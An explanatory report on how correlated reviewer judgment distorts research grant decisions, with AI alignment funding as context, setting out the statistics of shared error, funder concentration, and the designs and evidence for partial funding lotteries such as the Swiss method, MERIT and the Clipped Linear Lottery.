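# Partial lotteries, impact certificates and retroactive funding as remedies for correlated grant judgment

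## What is correlated grant judgment, and what are the proposed remedies?

Correlated grant judgment is the tendency of people who evaluate research proposals to make the same errors because they share assumptions, training, information or a funder. When the correlation is strong, additional reviewers add little information, and a mistake about one project recurs in decisions on many others. Three funding methods are supposed to reduce the damage: partial lotteries, which draw lots among proposals that pass a quality check; retroactive funding, which pays for results after the work is done; and impact certificates, which are sold as shares in those later payments. The problem matters a good deal in AI alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, because a handful of donors pay for most of the work outside the AI companies.

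### How a funder decides

Research grants are usually prospective, meaning that the funder pays before the work is done, based on a judgment of what it will achieve. An applicant writes a proposal with a question, a method and a budget. Several reviewers, usually specialists, read and score it. A panel then compares the scores, debates the difficult cases and ranks the proposals. The funder pays for proposals from the top of the ranking down, and the point where the funder's money runs out is called the funding line.

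Private foundations often skip much of this. Manifund, a charity that runs a public grants platform, reports in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) that staff at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder of AI safety, find most of their grants through their own research rather than applications. A typical Coefficient Giving grant needs active approval from one person besides the investigator, according to the funder's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

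Grant panels' decisions are less certain than their rankings suggest. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) reviews the evidence, including a 2011 study in which Graves and colleagues resampled the reviewers' scores from an Australian funding round. Of the 620 funded proposals, 59% would sometimes have missed out with a different draw of reviewers. Only 9% of all 2,705 applications were funded under every draw.

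### Noise and shared bias

The Australian result is a measurement of noise, meaning error that differs from one reviewer to the next. One reviewer is tired, another dislikes the writing, a third happens to know the method well. Averaging more scores shrinks error of this kind. In another study that Wang cites, covering 1,561 reviews of 280 applications, the mean score predicted the funding board's decision much better than any single reviewer's score did, though with no material gain past four reviewers. (The yardstick there was the board's decision, so the result concerns agreement between judges and leaves open whether either of them picked good research.)

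Shared bias is error that reviewers have in common, so averaging their scores does not remove it. Resampling reviewers cannot detect it either, because if every available reviewer underrates a line of work, every draw rejects it and the decision looks stable.

The two can be separated with a little algebra. Treat each judge's error as the sum of a part common to all the judges and a part peculiar to that judge. Let σ² be the variance of one judge's whole error and ρ the correlation between any two judges' errors. The common part then has variance ρσ² and each individual part (1−ρ)σ². Averaging n scores divides the variance of the individual parts by n and leaves the common part as it was, since every score contains it. The error variance of the average is therefore

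σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/n].

When ρ = 0, this reduces to σ²/n, so a funder can make the error as small as it likes by hiring more reviewers. Adding reviewers does not shrink the first term for any higher ρ.

Take ten judges with ρ = 0.5. Their average has an error variance of 0.55σ², where ten independent judges would have brought it down to 0.1σ². To find how many independent judges would do as well as these ten, set σ²/m equal to the expression above and solve for m. The answer is

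m = n/(1+(n−1)ρ),

which for this panel is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Ninety more judges of the same kind would raise the figure to 1.98, and no number of them could take it past 1/ρ, which is 2. Ten judges with ρ = 0.1 are worth 5.3 independent ones. So a funder with a correlated panel gains far more from finding judges who err differently than from finding more judges.

The formula assumes that every judge has the same variance and every pair of judges has the same correlation, whereas real reviewers come in clusters. Shared error does harm when it varies with the kind of proposal, because it then moves a whole approach up or down the ranking. If all reviewers mark every proposal one point too high, the ranking does not change and the error does no harm.

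There is some evidence that reviewers' errors are correlated in this way. A systematic review of 105 studies, summarised by Wang, found that reviewers' verdicts on proposals are poor predictors of how the funded work turns out, and that the best-documented effect of review is to disadvantage innovative proposals. Evaluators also give lower scores to work that is intellectually further from their own, so if a panel's members all do similar work, the same proposals will seem distant to each of them. Discussion may increase the correlation. In panels modelled on those of the US National Institutes of Health, it raised agreement within panels but lowered it between them, which suggests that members moved towards each other's views without judging merit more accurately.

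The value ρ = 0.5 is only an illustration. Measuring the true value would require knowing how good all the proposals were, including the rejected ones, and Wang points out that funders ordinarily observe outcomes only for the work they paid for. Agreement among scores can't be used instead, since judges may agree because they are right or because they are making the same mistake.

### Many projects, one assumption

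A funder usually supports a set of research projects in the hope that some succeed, and seldom cares about any single grant. Correlated judgment does the most damage to the set as a whole.

Suppose a funder backs twenty projects, each with a 20% chance of success. If the projects succeed or fail independently, the chance that all twenty fail is 0.8 to the twentieth power, about 1.2%. Now suppose all twenty rest on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each project has a 40% chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail. Each project still has a 20% chance overall and the funder still expects four successes, but the chance that all twenty fail is now about 50%, a difference that no single proposal would reveal.

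The projects' titles would not reveal a shared assumption either. In alignment, one project might probe the internal workings of language models, another might build tests for dangerous behaviour and a third might train models to supervise other models. All three may depend on future AI systems resembling present ones, even though they look like separate bets. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes the company making a similar point about the need for work that would matter "even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale". A panel whose members all take present methods for granted could fund twenty such projects and sincerely believe it had diversified.

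### Who pays for alignment research

No public source separates alignment research from AI safety as a whole, which also includes policy, security and training programmes. Manifund keeps the fullest current list for AI safety, last updated on 1 November 2026. The shares below come from adding up that list's rows.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Share of 2026 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | 54% |
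| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | 11% |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | 2% |
| Long-Term Future Fund, now the Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | 0.2% |
| Five smaller funders | about $31M | about $89M | 5% |

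On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the money in 2025. Its share would be about 69% using its own lower count of $351 million for technical AI safety, security and field-building. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. One of its 2026 grants, $160 million to a new alignment organisation called Resolution, is two and a half times the size of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's entire main round. Coefficient Giving's share therefore falls in the table even as the amount it gives rises, and much of that fall depends on the OpenAI Foundation spending what Manifund expects.

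These percentages are rough. Manifund warns that many entries are best guesses and that some money is counted twice, such as when one funder gives through another. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but it had not published a list by November. Coefficient Giving's public database omits several of its largest recent grants, including the one to Resolution. The table gives the Survival and Flourishing Fund's total across all causes; *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts the AI portion of its 2025 round at about $29 million out of $34.33 million. Manifund has also built a database of $2.8 billion in AI safety funding going back to 2003, but *Announcing Trace* explains that the database uses rough estimates where funders report nothing.

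Government programmes and AI companies are missing from the table. The best documented case involving both is the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Its backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI gave $7.5 million and, as Business Today reports, said that its money would not influence which projects were selected. The other backers' individual contributions are not public. Some companies support outside researchers directly. For example, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's own model-training service. None of these sources gives the companies' spending on safety research by their own staff, so nobody can work out a share of the whole field from them.

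There are also fewer independent donors than the table suggests. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient Giving's money. Moskovitz also provided $29.03 million of the $63.13 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its 2026 main round, and Jaan Tallinn, the fund's original donor, provided the rest. According to Manifund, Moskovitz, Tallinn and the Long-Term Future Fund are among the first funders of Lightcone Commons, a new scheme that pools donors' money and allocates it with help from part-time evaluators. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals for years, announced its closure in August 2026 and is passing most of its remaining money through Lightcone's first round.

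Some of the advisers overlap as well. Lightcone Commons had confirmed fifteen evaluators by November. One, Lowe Lundin, heads the Transformative AI Fund. Another, Zvi Mowshowitz, writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (thezvi, 2025) that he had already served three times as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and that the shortage of time made "substantial reliance on heuristics" inevitable. Hurried judges in a small community may well rely on the same heuristics. Grantees also advise funders. The research group FAR.AI secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025, and its principal supporters include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund's staff asked a panel of nine outside organisations, including FAR.AI, for non-binding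 opinions on 30 to 35 contested grants.

All this shows that evaluators share money and people, but it doesn't show that they share errors. Two evaluators can draw on one donor and still disagree about nearly everything. Some arrangements also work against correlated judgment. The Survival and Flourishing Fund split its 2026 round into three tracks with different aims. In *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, Shapira (2026), who was one of the recommenders, counts six recommenders on the main track and three on each of the others. The Astralis Foundation draws on more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

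A fall in the value of AI companies could also shrink many funders' budgets at once. According to Shapira, Tallinn is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, and Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes are both heavily exposed to AI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported a projection by Coefficient Giving's chief executive that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic has since done so. Its seven founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, but it is unknown how much of that will reach AI safety. Shared exposure to AI companies correlates funders' budgets rather than their judgment, though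 new donors who made their money at the same few companies may also hold similar views.

### The three remedies

A partial lottery, also called partial randomisation, uses review to sort proposals and chance to decide among some of them. Reviewers first check which proposals meet the quality threshold for entering the draw, and the funder then draws winners from that pool, though schemes differ in how they define the pool. The Health Research Council of New Zealand runs one such scheme. *Research funder's handbook*, by Bendiscioli, Firpo and colleagues, presents it as a case study alongside programmes at the Volkswagen Foundation, the Swiss National Science Foundation and the Austrian Science Fund. Supporters claim that reviewers can tell a sound proposal from a poor one but cannot reliably rank the sound ones. If so, a draw loses little information, and it stops the panel's shared tastes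 from settling every close case in the same direction, because unconventional work that merely passes has the same chance as work the panel loves.

In retroactive funding, a body called the retroactive funder judges finished work and pays for it based on what it achieved. The argument for it is that recognising a useful result is easier than predicting one. A panel that would have dismissed an approach in advance can still see years later that it worked. Researchers who expect such a payment also have a reason to pursue ideas that no committee would have backed. On this view, evaluators' shared assumptions about which methods look promising should have less influence, because evaluators no longer have to forecast.

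Researchers still need money while they work, and impact certificates are meant to supply it. An impact certificate is a tradable claim to the credit for a project, and therefore to any retroactive payment for it. Investors buy certificates early, which pays for the research, and retroactive funders buy them later if the project turns out well. This arrangement is called an impact market. Its proponents claim that it replaces one committee's forecast with those of many people who risk their own money. An investor who spots a good project that the established funders have overlooked can buy its certificate cheaply and profit when the retroactive funder pays, so the market rewards people for disagreeing with the prevailing view when that view is wrong.

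## How does a partial lottery choose?

Partial lotteries differ in which proposals enter the draw, what chance each has, and whether the draw comes before or after expert review. Some designs use chance to decide every award. Others use it for only a few proposals in every hundred and otherwise work like an ordinary grant competition.

### Drawing from every proposal that passes

In the simplest design, every proposal that meets a single quality threshold has the same chance in the draw. Fang and Casadevall (2016) argued for a version of this, which they called a "modified lottery", in *Research Funding*.

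The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, uses the design for its Small Research Grants. Its Fellows check each application against the threshold, and every application they consider fundable enters a random draw. According to the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), the latest round attracted more than 1,100 applications, and about 60% of applicants usually pass. That would put roughly 660 in the draw.

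If m proposals pass the threshold and the funder can afford k of them, each has a k/m chance of being funded. A proposal that every reviewer admired has the same chance as one that barely passed. The process is close to a conventional competition if the threshold is so high that only slightly more proposals pass than the funder can afford, and close to a pure lottery if it is so low that nearly all pass.

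### Funding the best and drawing among the middle

Some funders are unwilling to risk losing their strongest proposals in a lottery. They set two cut-offs, fund every proposal above the upper one, reject every proposal below the lower one and choose at random among those in between. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, call this three-tier design the most common in practice. They count the British Academy among its users, although the Academy makes no automatic awards.

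A panel can fix the two cut-offs by hand. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, instead derive them from the amount of doubt in the scores. Panel members at the Swiss foundation mark proposals from 1 (poor) to 6 (outstanding). In the basic statistical model, the score that assessor j gives to proposal i is

y_ij = ȳ + θ_i + λ_ij + random error,

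where ȳ is the mean of all the scores, θ_i is the quality of the proposal relative to that mean, and λ_ij reflects how strict or generous the assessor is. If one assessor marks every proposal low, the model attributes the low marks to the assessor and corrects for them. It can't do the same for an error that all the assessors make about one proposal, which ends up in θ_i as if it were quality.

Fitting the model gives a probability distribution for each θ_i, from which Heyard and colleagues calculate an expected rank:

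ER_i = 1 + Σ Pr(θ_i ≤ θ_k), summed over every other proposal k.

Suppose the first of three proposals has a 20% chance of being no better than the second and a 10% chance of being no better than the third. Its expected rank is 1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.3. Unlike an average score, the expected rank reflects whether the marks behind a narrow lead are consistent or erratic.

The funder lists the proposals by expected rank and draws a provisional funding line at the last one it can afford. Each proposal has a credible interval, a range that contains its true rank with a stated probability if the model is right. The funder funds proposals whose intervals lie entirely on the better side of the line and rejects those whose intervals lie entirely on the worse side. Proposals whose intervals cross the line enter a lottery for the remaining awards.

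Heyard and colleagues tried the method on scores from a February 2020 round of fellowships for recent doctoral graduates. Referees had already sorted the applications into "fund", "discuss" and "reject", so the method covered only the "discuss" group. The medicine panel had 14 proposals in that group and money for seven. The method selected the top five, rejected the bottom five and drew two winners from the remaining four. A science and engineering panel had 18 proposals and money for six. The method selected four outright and again drew two from four. The other three panels needed no draw.

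These draws were small partly because Heyard and colleagues used narrow, 50% credible intervals. They describe this as "a political choice" to keep the random groups small, since lotteries are controversial. A 50% interval misses the true rank half the time. If it leaves out a quarter of the probability at each end, a proposal funded without a draw may have nearly a one-in-four chance of truly ranking below the funding line. A 90% interval would put more proposals in the draw.

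The SNSF's own public account, *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker*, describes a more modest use of chance. Since 2021, panels in all its schemes have been free to draw lots between proposals they cannot separate on objective criteria. The first draw in project funding, in March 2021, affected 9 of 278 proposals. Each proposal's number goes on a piece of paper inside an opaque capsule, and a member of the panel or staff is filmed drawing the capsules from a clear bowl. Applicants learn from the decision letter if a draw settled their case.

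### Adding a draw to a jury's choices

The Volkswagen Foundation, a large private funder in Germany, introduced a different arrangement in 2017 for "Experiment!", a programme for unusual and risky research ideas. Knoke describes the steps in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*. Staff cut the applications to a shortlist of 80 to 120. Two jury members with relevant expertise assessed whether each shortlisted proposal was eligible for funding, and the whole jury then chose the best 15 to 20. All the eligible proposals, including the jury's choices, then went into a lottery drum, and the foundation drew as many proposals as the jury had chosen while its legal adviser watched.

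A proposal can therefore win an award in two ways. Suppose that 100 proposals are eligible, the jury picks 20 and the foundation draws 20 from the full 100. A proposal that the jury passed over has a 25% chance if the foundation redraws whenever it draws a jury choice, and a 20% chance if it does not. The drawn proposals, including any the jury also picked, are a random sample of all eligible proposals, so the foundation can compare them with the jury's selections.

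The "Experiment!" draw includes much lower-ranked proposals than the Swiss one. Any eligible proposal enters, even if the jury placed it last, whereas a Swiss proposal enters only if its interval crosses the funding line.

### Drawing before review

In all these schemes, applicants write full proposals and reviewers read them before anyone draws lots. The Stiftung Innovation in der Hochschullehre (StIL), a German foundation that pays for new ideas in university teaching, reverses the order in its Freiraum programme. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, give the numbers for 2024:

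| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Expressions of interest, at most 1,500 characters each | 6,033 |
| Eligible | 5,792 |
| Drawn and invited to write a full proposal | 500 |
| Full proposals received, at most 9,000 characters each | 461 |
| Funded after peer review | 152 |

An eligible applicant had an 8.6% chance of being selected in the draw. Those selected had a 30.4% chance of an award, so an eligible applicant's overall chance was about 2.6%.

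The main reason to draw first is to save work. If the draw comes at the end, applicants have already written the proposals that will fail, and reviewers have already read them. Luebber and colleagues also argue that a late draw cannot remove bias from earlier stages, including bias in who applies, because people with less support or less secure jobs may be unable to spend weeks on a proposal that is unlikely to be funded.

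StIL's peer reviewers make the final choice among the full proposals in the normal way. But more than nine in ten eligible ideas dropped out before any reviewer had seen them, and the best of the 5,792 was probably among them.

### Eight proposals under four designs

An invented example shows how much the design matters. Five reviewers score eight proposals from 1 to 6, and the funder can afford two. The table gives each proposal's mean score, a plausible range for its quality, and its chance of an award under four designs. A conventional panel would fund A and B.

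| Proposal | Mean score | Plausible range | Threshold draw | Draw near the funding line | Jury choice plus draw | Draw before review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.7 | 5.5–5.9 | 33% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| B | 5.0 | 4.6–5.4 | 33% | 33% | 20% | 50% |
| C | 4.9 | 4.6–5.2 | 33% | 33% | 20% | 43% |
| D | 4.8 | 4.5–5.1 | 33% | 33% | 20% | 31% |
| E | 4.6 | 4.3–4.9 | 33% | 0% | 20% | 19% |
| F | 4.1 | 3.8–4.4 | 33% | 0% | 20% | 7% |
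| G | 3.2 | 2.9–3.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| H | 2.5 | 2.2–2.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For the threshold draw, the quality threshold is 4.0. Six proposals pass and share two awards.

The draw near the funding line works like the Swiss one but uses ranges of scores instead of ranges of ranks. The line is at 5.0, the score of the second-best proposal. A's whole range is above the line, so A receives an award. The ranges of B, C and D include 5.0, so those three enter a draw for the other award. E's range stops at 4.9, so E is left out. If the panel had set its own cut-offs at 5.5 and 4.5, E would have joined the draw, and each of the four proposals would have had a 25% chance of winning the award.

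In the Volkswagen arrangement, the jury chooses A and the funder draws one more from the six eligible proposals, redrawing if A comes up.

When the draw comes before review, the funder draws four of the eight, and reviewers fund the best two of those four. A has only a 50% chance of funding because it must be drawn to reach the reviewers. C must also be drawn, but it loses if A and B are both drawn too, so its chance is 3/7. These figures assume that reviewers would rank the full proposals in the order of the scores shown.

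The threshold draw can lead the funder to fund F and reject A, even though every plausible value for A is higher than every plausible value for F. Four of the 15 possible pairs of winners include F but not A, so the chance of this is 27%.

### Why use chance at all?

Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) prove in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* that uncertainty about which proposals are better is not a sufficient reason to use a lottery, although funders often justify lotteries this way.

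Suppose a funder has a complete probability model, meaning one that specifies how likely every combination of true qualities and review scores is. The funder sees the scores y and wants to maximise the expected value of its decision, by whatever measure of value it likes. Write U(π | y) for the expected value of choosing ranking π once the scores are known. A rule that uses chance picks each ranking π with some probability q(π), so its expected value is

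Σ q(π) U(π | y).

A lottery's expected value is a weighted average of the values of the individual rankings, and an average can't exceed its largest member. There are finitely many rankings, so at least one has the highest value, and a funder that always chooses it does at least as well as it could with any lottery. If several tie for the highest value, drawing lots among them gives the same expected value as choosing any one of them.

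Suppose a funder with two awards to make is sure that proposal A is the best and gives B, C, D and E probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of being second best. Funding A and B gives a 40% chance of choosing the best two. Funding A and choosing the second winner by an equal draw among the other four gives a 25% chance, the average of the four probabilities. Unequal odds in the draw would change this figure but could not raise it above 40%.

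The result applies to the Swiss method, which starts from a probability model of this kind and then draws lots. By the model's own estimates, a funder would do at least as well by skipping the draw. The loss seems to be small, however. When Goldberg and colleagues simulated reviews from the model, the Swiss lottery selected about as many of the truly best proposals as a fixed choice based on the same model. Ranking by plain average scores did much worse because it didn't correct for strict and generous reviewers. Most of the improvement over a conventional ranking therefore came from the statistical correction, which doesn't need a lottery.

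The theorem covers measures of value that concern the whole set of awards, so a funder that wants its projects to rest on different assumptions can also find the best set without chance, provided that it trusts its model. But the measure depends only on the ranking the funder chooses and the true quality of the proposals. It therefore excludes other possible effects of a draw, which may save panel time, change what people dare to propose or seem fairer to applicants. The UK Metascience Unit, a government body that Goldberg and colleagues quote in their 2026 paper, reported that panellists spend less time on close cases when they can "agree to disagree" and leave the result to a draw.

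The proof also requires a complete model, and funders rarely have good grounds for one. They can't easily check a model without outcomes for the rejected proposals, and models of reviewers' errors have often performed poorly in practice.

### Guarding against the worst case

The 2025 paper's argument for chance begins with a funder that knows only a range for each proposal. The funder can't say how likely each value in that range is, or how likely each possible ranking of the proposals is. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. A range might run from a proposal's lowest score to its highest, or it might show how far the average could move if the missing reviewers had given the best or worst possible marks.

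The funder judges one proposal better than another only when their ranges do not overlap. If the bottom of A's range is above the top of F's, A is better. If the ranges of B and E overlap, either could be better, however different their average scores are. Any ranking that keeps the non-overlapping pairs in order could be the true one.

Goldberg and colleagues then ask for two things. The first, which they call ex ante optimality, concerns the chances before the draw. The funder gives each proposal i a probability p_i of selection, with the probabilities adding up to the number of awards, k. For each possible true ranking, it adds up the p_i of the proposals in that ranking's top k, which gives the number of truly best proposals it can expect to fund. It then sets the probabilities so that the lowest of these totals is as high as possible:

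maximise over p the minimum over possible rankings σ of Σ p_i, summed over the top k proposals in σ.

A partial lottery sets its probabilities as if an opponent will see them and then pick the ranking that is worst for the funder, among those the evidence allows. Chance helps because the opponent can exploit a fixed choice. Suppose a funder has one award and two proposals whose possible ranks overlap. If it always picks the first and the second is better, it has no chance of funding the better one. Tossing a coin guarantees a 50% chance.

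The other requirement, ex post validity, applies to the result of the draw. If one proposal's range lies entirely above another's, the funder may not fund the weaker one and reject the stronger. The threshold draw in the example breaks this rule whenever F wins and A loses.

Goldberg and colleagues meet both requirements with an algorithm called MERIT (Maximin Efficient Randomized Interval Top-k). Finding the best probabilities is a linear programme, a standard optimisation problem, but there can be too many possible top-k sets to list. MERIT therefore starts with a few constraints, solves the problem, finds the rankings under which the current answer does worst, adds them as constraints and solves again until no new ones appear. Wherever a clearly weaker proposal could displace a clearly stronger one, it then moves probability from the weaker to the stronger, which cannot lower the guaranteed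 total. Finally, it draws the winners using the resulting probabilities. The researchers ran it on more than 11,000 conference papers in under five minutes on a laptop.

In the eight-proposal example, A is certain to be in the true top two. The other could be B, C, D or E, since their ranges overlap, while F is clearly worse than A, B, C and D. MERIT funds A and gives B, C, D and E a 25% chance each, so on average it funds 1.25 of the true top two, whichever of the four is second best. The draw near the funding line averages 1.33 if B, C or D is second best, but 1 if E is, because E has no chance of selection. Funding A and B outright gives 2 if the ranking is right and 1 if it is wrong.

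MERIT has a higher guarantee here because it ignores information that many funders would want to use. B averages 5.0 and E averages 4.6, but MERIT gives them equal chances because their ranges overlap. If the probabilities in the previous section were right, choosing A and B would fund 1.4 of the true top two on average, while MERIT would fund only 1.25. Whether MERIT is better therefore depends on how much the funder trusts small differences between scores. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that a funder with a trustworthy probability model may do better with a fixed choice.

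In their tests, MERIT performed about as well as the Swiss lottery when reviews followed the Swiss probability model. Judged by the worst case, which MERIT is designed to optimise, it selected more of the top proposals, by up to 19% of the number of awards. On the Swiss foundation's actual 2020 scores, the two methods hardly differed. MERIT funded 28.3% of proposals outright and put 3.4% into the draw, while the Swiss method funded 28.0% outright and put 3.7% into the draw. The choice of ranges mattered much more. When the ranges allowed for every value a missing score might have taken, both methods put 26.9% of proposals into the draw.

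### When one reviewer changes a score

Cut-offs also give tiny differences in score new importance at the edge of the pool, although a draw is supposed to make such differences matter less. In the example, if one of F's five reviewers takes off a point, F's average falls from 4.1 to 3.9 and its chance under the threshold draw falls from 33% to zero.

Goldberg and colleagues measured the effect in 2026 using reviews from two machine learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and the Swiss foundation's grant scores. They simulated selecting 10% of the candidates and searched for the one-point change to a single review that shifted the selection probabilities most. With MERIT, that change moved one candidate's chance by 0.31 on the ICLR data, 0.32 on the NeurIPS data and 0.47 on the Swiss data, compared with 0.53, 0.63 and 0.92 with the Swiss method. These are the largest shifts the search found,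 so a typical change would matter less. The researchers also built each range by leaving out one reviewer at a time, which is cruder than the Swiss foundation's credible intervals, so the results do not measure its lottery exactly as designed.

Under existing designs, a larger budget can also lower a proposal's chances. In the 2025 paper, Goldberg and colleagues applied the Swiss method to the foundation's scores and found that raising the number of awards from 89 to 90 cut some proposals' chances from 75% to 52%. The extra award moved the funding line and brought more competitors into the draw.

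Their remedy is the Clipped Linear Lottery, in which a proposal's chance rises steadily with its score. Let u_i be the score of proposal i, usually the mean of its reviews on a scale from 0 to 1. Its chance of selection is

p_i = min{1, max{0, w·u_i + b}}.

The slope w determines how quickly a proposal's chance of an award rises with its score. The funder then sets b so that the probabilities add up to the number of awards. Clipping replaces any value below 0 with 0 and any value above 1 with 1, so very weak proposals have no chance and very strong ones are certain of an award.

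Goldberg and colleagues illustrate the formula with four candidates and two awards, using w = 2 and b = −0.6. A candidate with a score of 0.4 has a 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2 chance of an award, and one with a score of 0.7 has a 0.8 chance. The formula gives zero or less for the weakest candidate, whose chance is therefore 0, and at least 1 for the strongest, whose chance is therefore 1. The four chances add up to 2, the number of awards.

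The funder chooses the slope w according to how much influence one review should have. Suppose changing one review's score by δ is allowed to move the selection probabilities by at most Lδ in total, and each proposal's score is the mean of r reviews. The funder then sets w = Lr/2. The 2 is needed because the number of awards is fixed, so any probability one proposal gains is lost by the others, and the total movement can be twice the change in that proposal's own probability.

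The next table applies the lottery to the earlier example, with a slope of 50 percentage points of chance per point on the six-point scale. One of E's reviewers then raises a score by one point, which lifts E's average from 4.6 to 4.8 and moves its whole range up by 0.2.

| Proposal | Draw near the line, before | Draw near the line, after | Clipped Linear, before | Clipped Linear, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
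| A | 100% | 100% | 75% | 73% |
| B | 33% | 25% | 40% | 38% |
| C | 33% | 25% | 35% | 33% |
| D | 33% | 25% | 30% | 28% |
| E | 0% | 25% | 20% | 28% |
| F, G and H | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Under the draw near the funding line, E's chance rises from zero to one in four, and B, C and D each lose eight percentage points. Under the Clipped Linear Lottery, E gains eight percentage points and each of the others loses two. D and E now have the same average score and the same chance.

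This stability lowers the expected quality of the funded proposals, as judged by the reviewers' scores. A flatter slope gives weaker proposals more of the awards, and a completely flat one gives every proposal the same chance. Goldberg and colleagues measure this loss as regret, the total score that the funder expects to lose compared with funding the top k of n proposals. With mean scores, the Clipped Linear Lottery's regret is never more than k(1 − k/n)/(2Lr). They also prove that, unless the funder demands a very flat rule, no equally stable rule can guarantee less than (1 − k/n) times that amount. When a funder selects 10% of proposals, the best possible rule could therefore improve on the guarantee by at most a tenth.

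Stability can also conflict with ex post validity. In the table, A misses out a quarter of the time even though its range lies above all the others. Doubling the slope guarantees A an award and gives B, C, D and E chances of 42.5%, 32.5%, 22.5% and 2.5%, but it also gives a single review more influence. The conflict is sharpest when the ranges are too narrow to overlap. Ex post validity then requires the funder to follow the ranking exactly, so a tiny change that swaps the proposals on either side of the funding line moves one from certain success to certain failure. A funder can require wider gaps before it calls one proposal clearly better than another, or it can adjust the probabilities to respect every clear case and give up the limit on one review's influence.

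## What have funders' lotteries shown?

Most of the evidence on how funding lotteries work in practice comes from six schemes, run by the Volkswagen Foundation, the British Academy, StIL, the Health Research Council of New Zealand, the UK's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) and the University of Leeds. In 2013, the New Zealand council became the first major government funder to award research grants by lot. NERC adopted a draw in 2023, and Leeds used one the same year for part of a small internal fund. The evaluators asked different questions, and most compared results from before and after a funder changed several things at once.

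| Scheme | What the evaluators compared | Size | Outcomes reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, Explorer Grants | Winners and losers of the draw; also a survey of applicants | 88 researchers; 126 survey replies | Output, applicants' effort, acceptance |
| Volkswagen Foundation, "Experiment!" | Drawn projects and jury choices; awards before and after 2017 | 183 projects, some from before the lottery | Output, who wins, acceptance |
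| British Academy, Small Research Grants | Rounds before and after 2022 | About 600 applications a round before, over 1,100 in the latest | Who applies, who wins |
| StIL, Freiraum | The lottery-first procedure and the one before it | 152 awards in 2024 | Who applies, who wins, cost, acceptance |
| NERC, Pushing the Frontiers | Four rounds with a draw and four rounds of older schemes | About 605 applications on each side | Who applies, who wins |
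| University of Leeds, research culture fund | One round with a draw and the previous round | 32 applications | Reviewers' effort, acceptance |

### Does research chosen by lot turn out worse?

New Zealand's Explorer Grants pay NZ$150,000, about US$100,000, for up to two years of work on ideas that might transform a field of health research. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020) describe the procedure in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*. Three panel members read each anonymous six-page application and vote yes or no on whether it is both potentially transformative and viable. An application with at least two yes votes enters the lottery. Chance alone then decides which of these applicants are funded, so if winners and losers later differ by more than luck would explain, the funding caused the difference.

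The Health Economics Research Centre at Oxford used the random allocation of grants to run a trial of the effects of funding, following 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Researchers who won the draw published at 0.95 times the rate of those who lost it (95% credible interval 0.67 to 1.39). For citations the ratio was 1.06 (0.79 to 1.43). Given the interval for publications, a grant could have cut a researcher's output by a third, raised it by nearly 40% or had no effect. The centre calls the results inconclusive and the study a proof of concept.

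This is the only randomised comparison among the six schemes. Both groups had passed the same panel and entered the same draw, so the trial compares having a grant with not having one. It doesn't show whether a lottery picks research as well as a panel does. Testing that would require another group of projects, chosen in order of merit, but New Zealand's panels only voted yes or no, so they produced no ranking.

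The trial gives some reason to be wary of publication counts. If a grant barely changes how much a researcher publishes, the number of papers that follow mostly reflects the researcher and is a poor guide to whether the funder picked a good idea. The intervals are wide, so the trial shows only that the effect may be this small.

The Volkswagen Foundation funded some projects chosen by a jury and others drawn by lottery, which comes closer to testing a lottery against a ranking. If the jury could tell which eligible proposals were best, its choices should have done better than the drawn ones. Knoke reports that 60% of the projects in each group led to publications and that the groups did not differ in patent applications. Ulrike Bischler, who supervised the programme for the foundation, concludes that the lottery brought in more varied grantees without lowering quality.

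The comparison is too small to establish that. The foundation funded 183 projects between 2013 and 2021 and began drawing lots only in 2017. Even if half of the 183 had come from the draw, which overstates its share, the margin of error on the difference between the two publication rates would be about plus or minus 14 percentage points. Any project that won by both routes would also make the two rates more similar.

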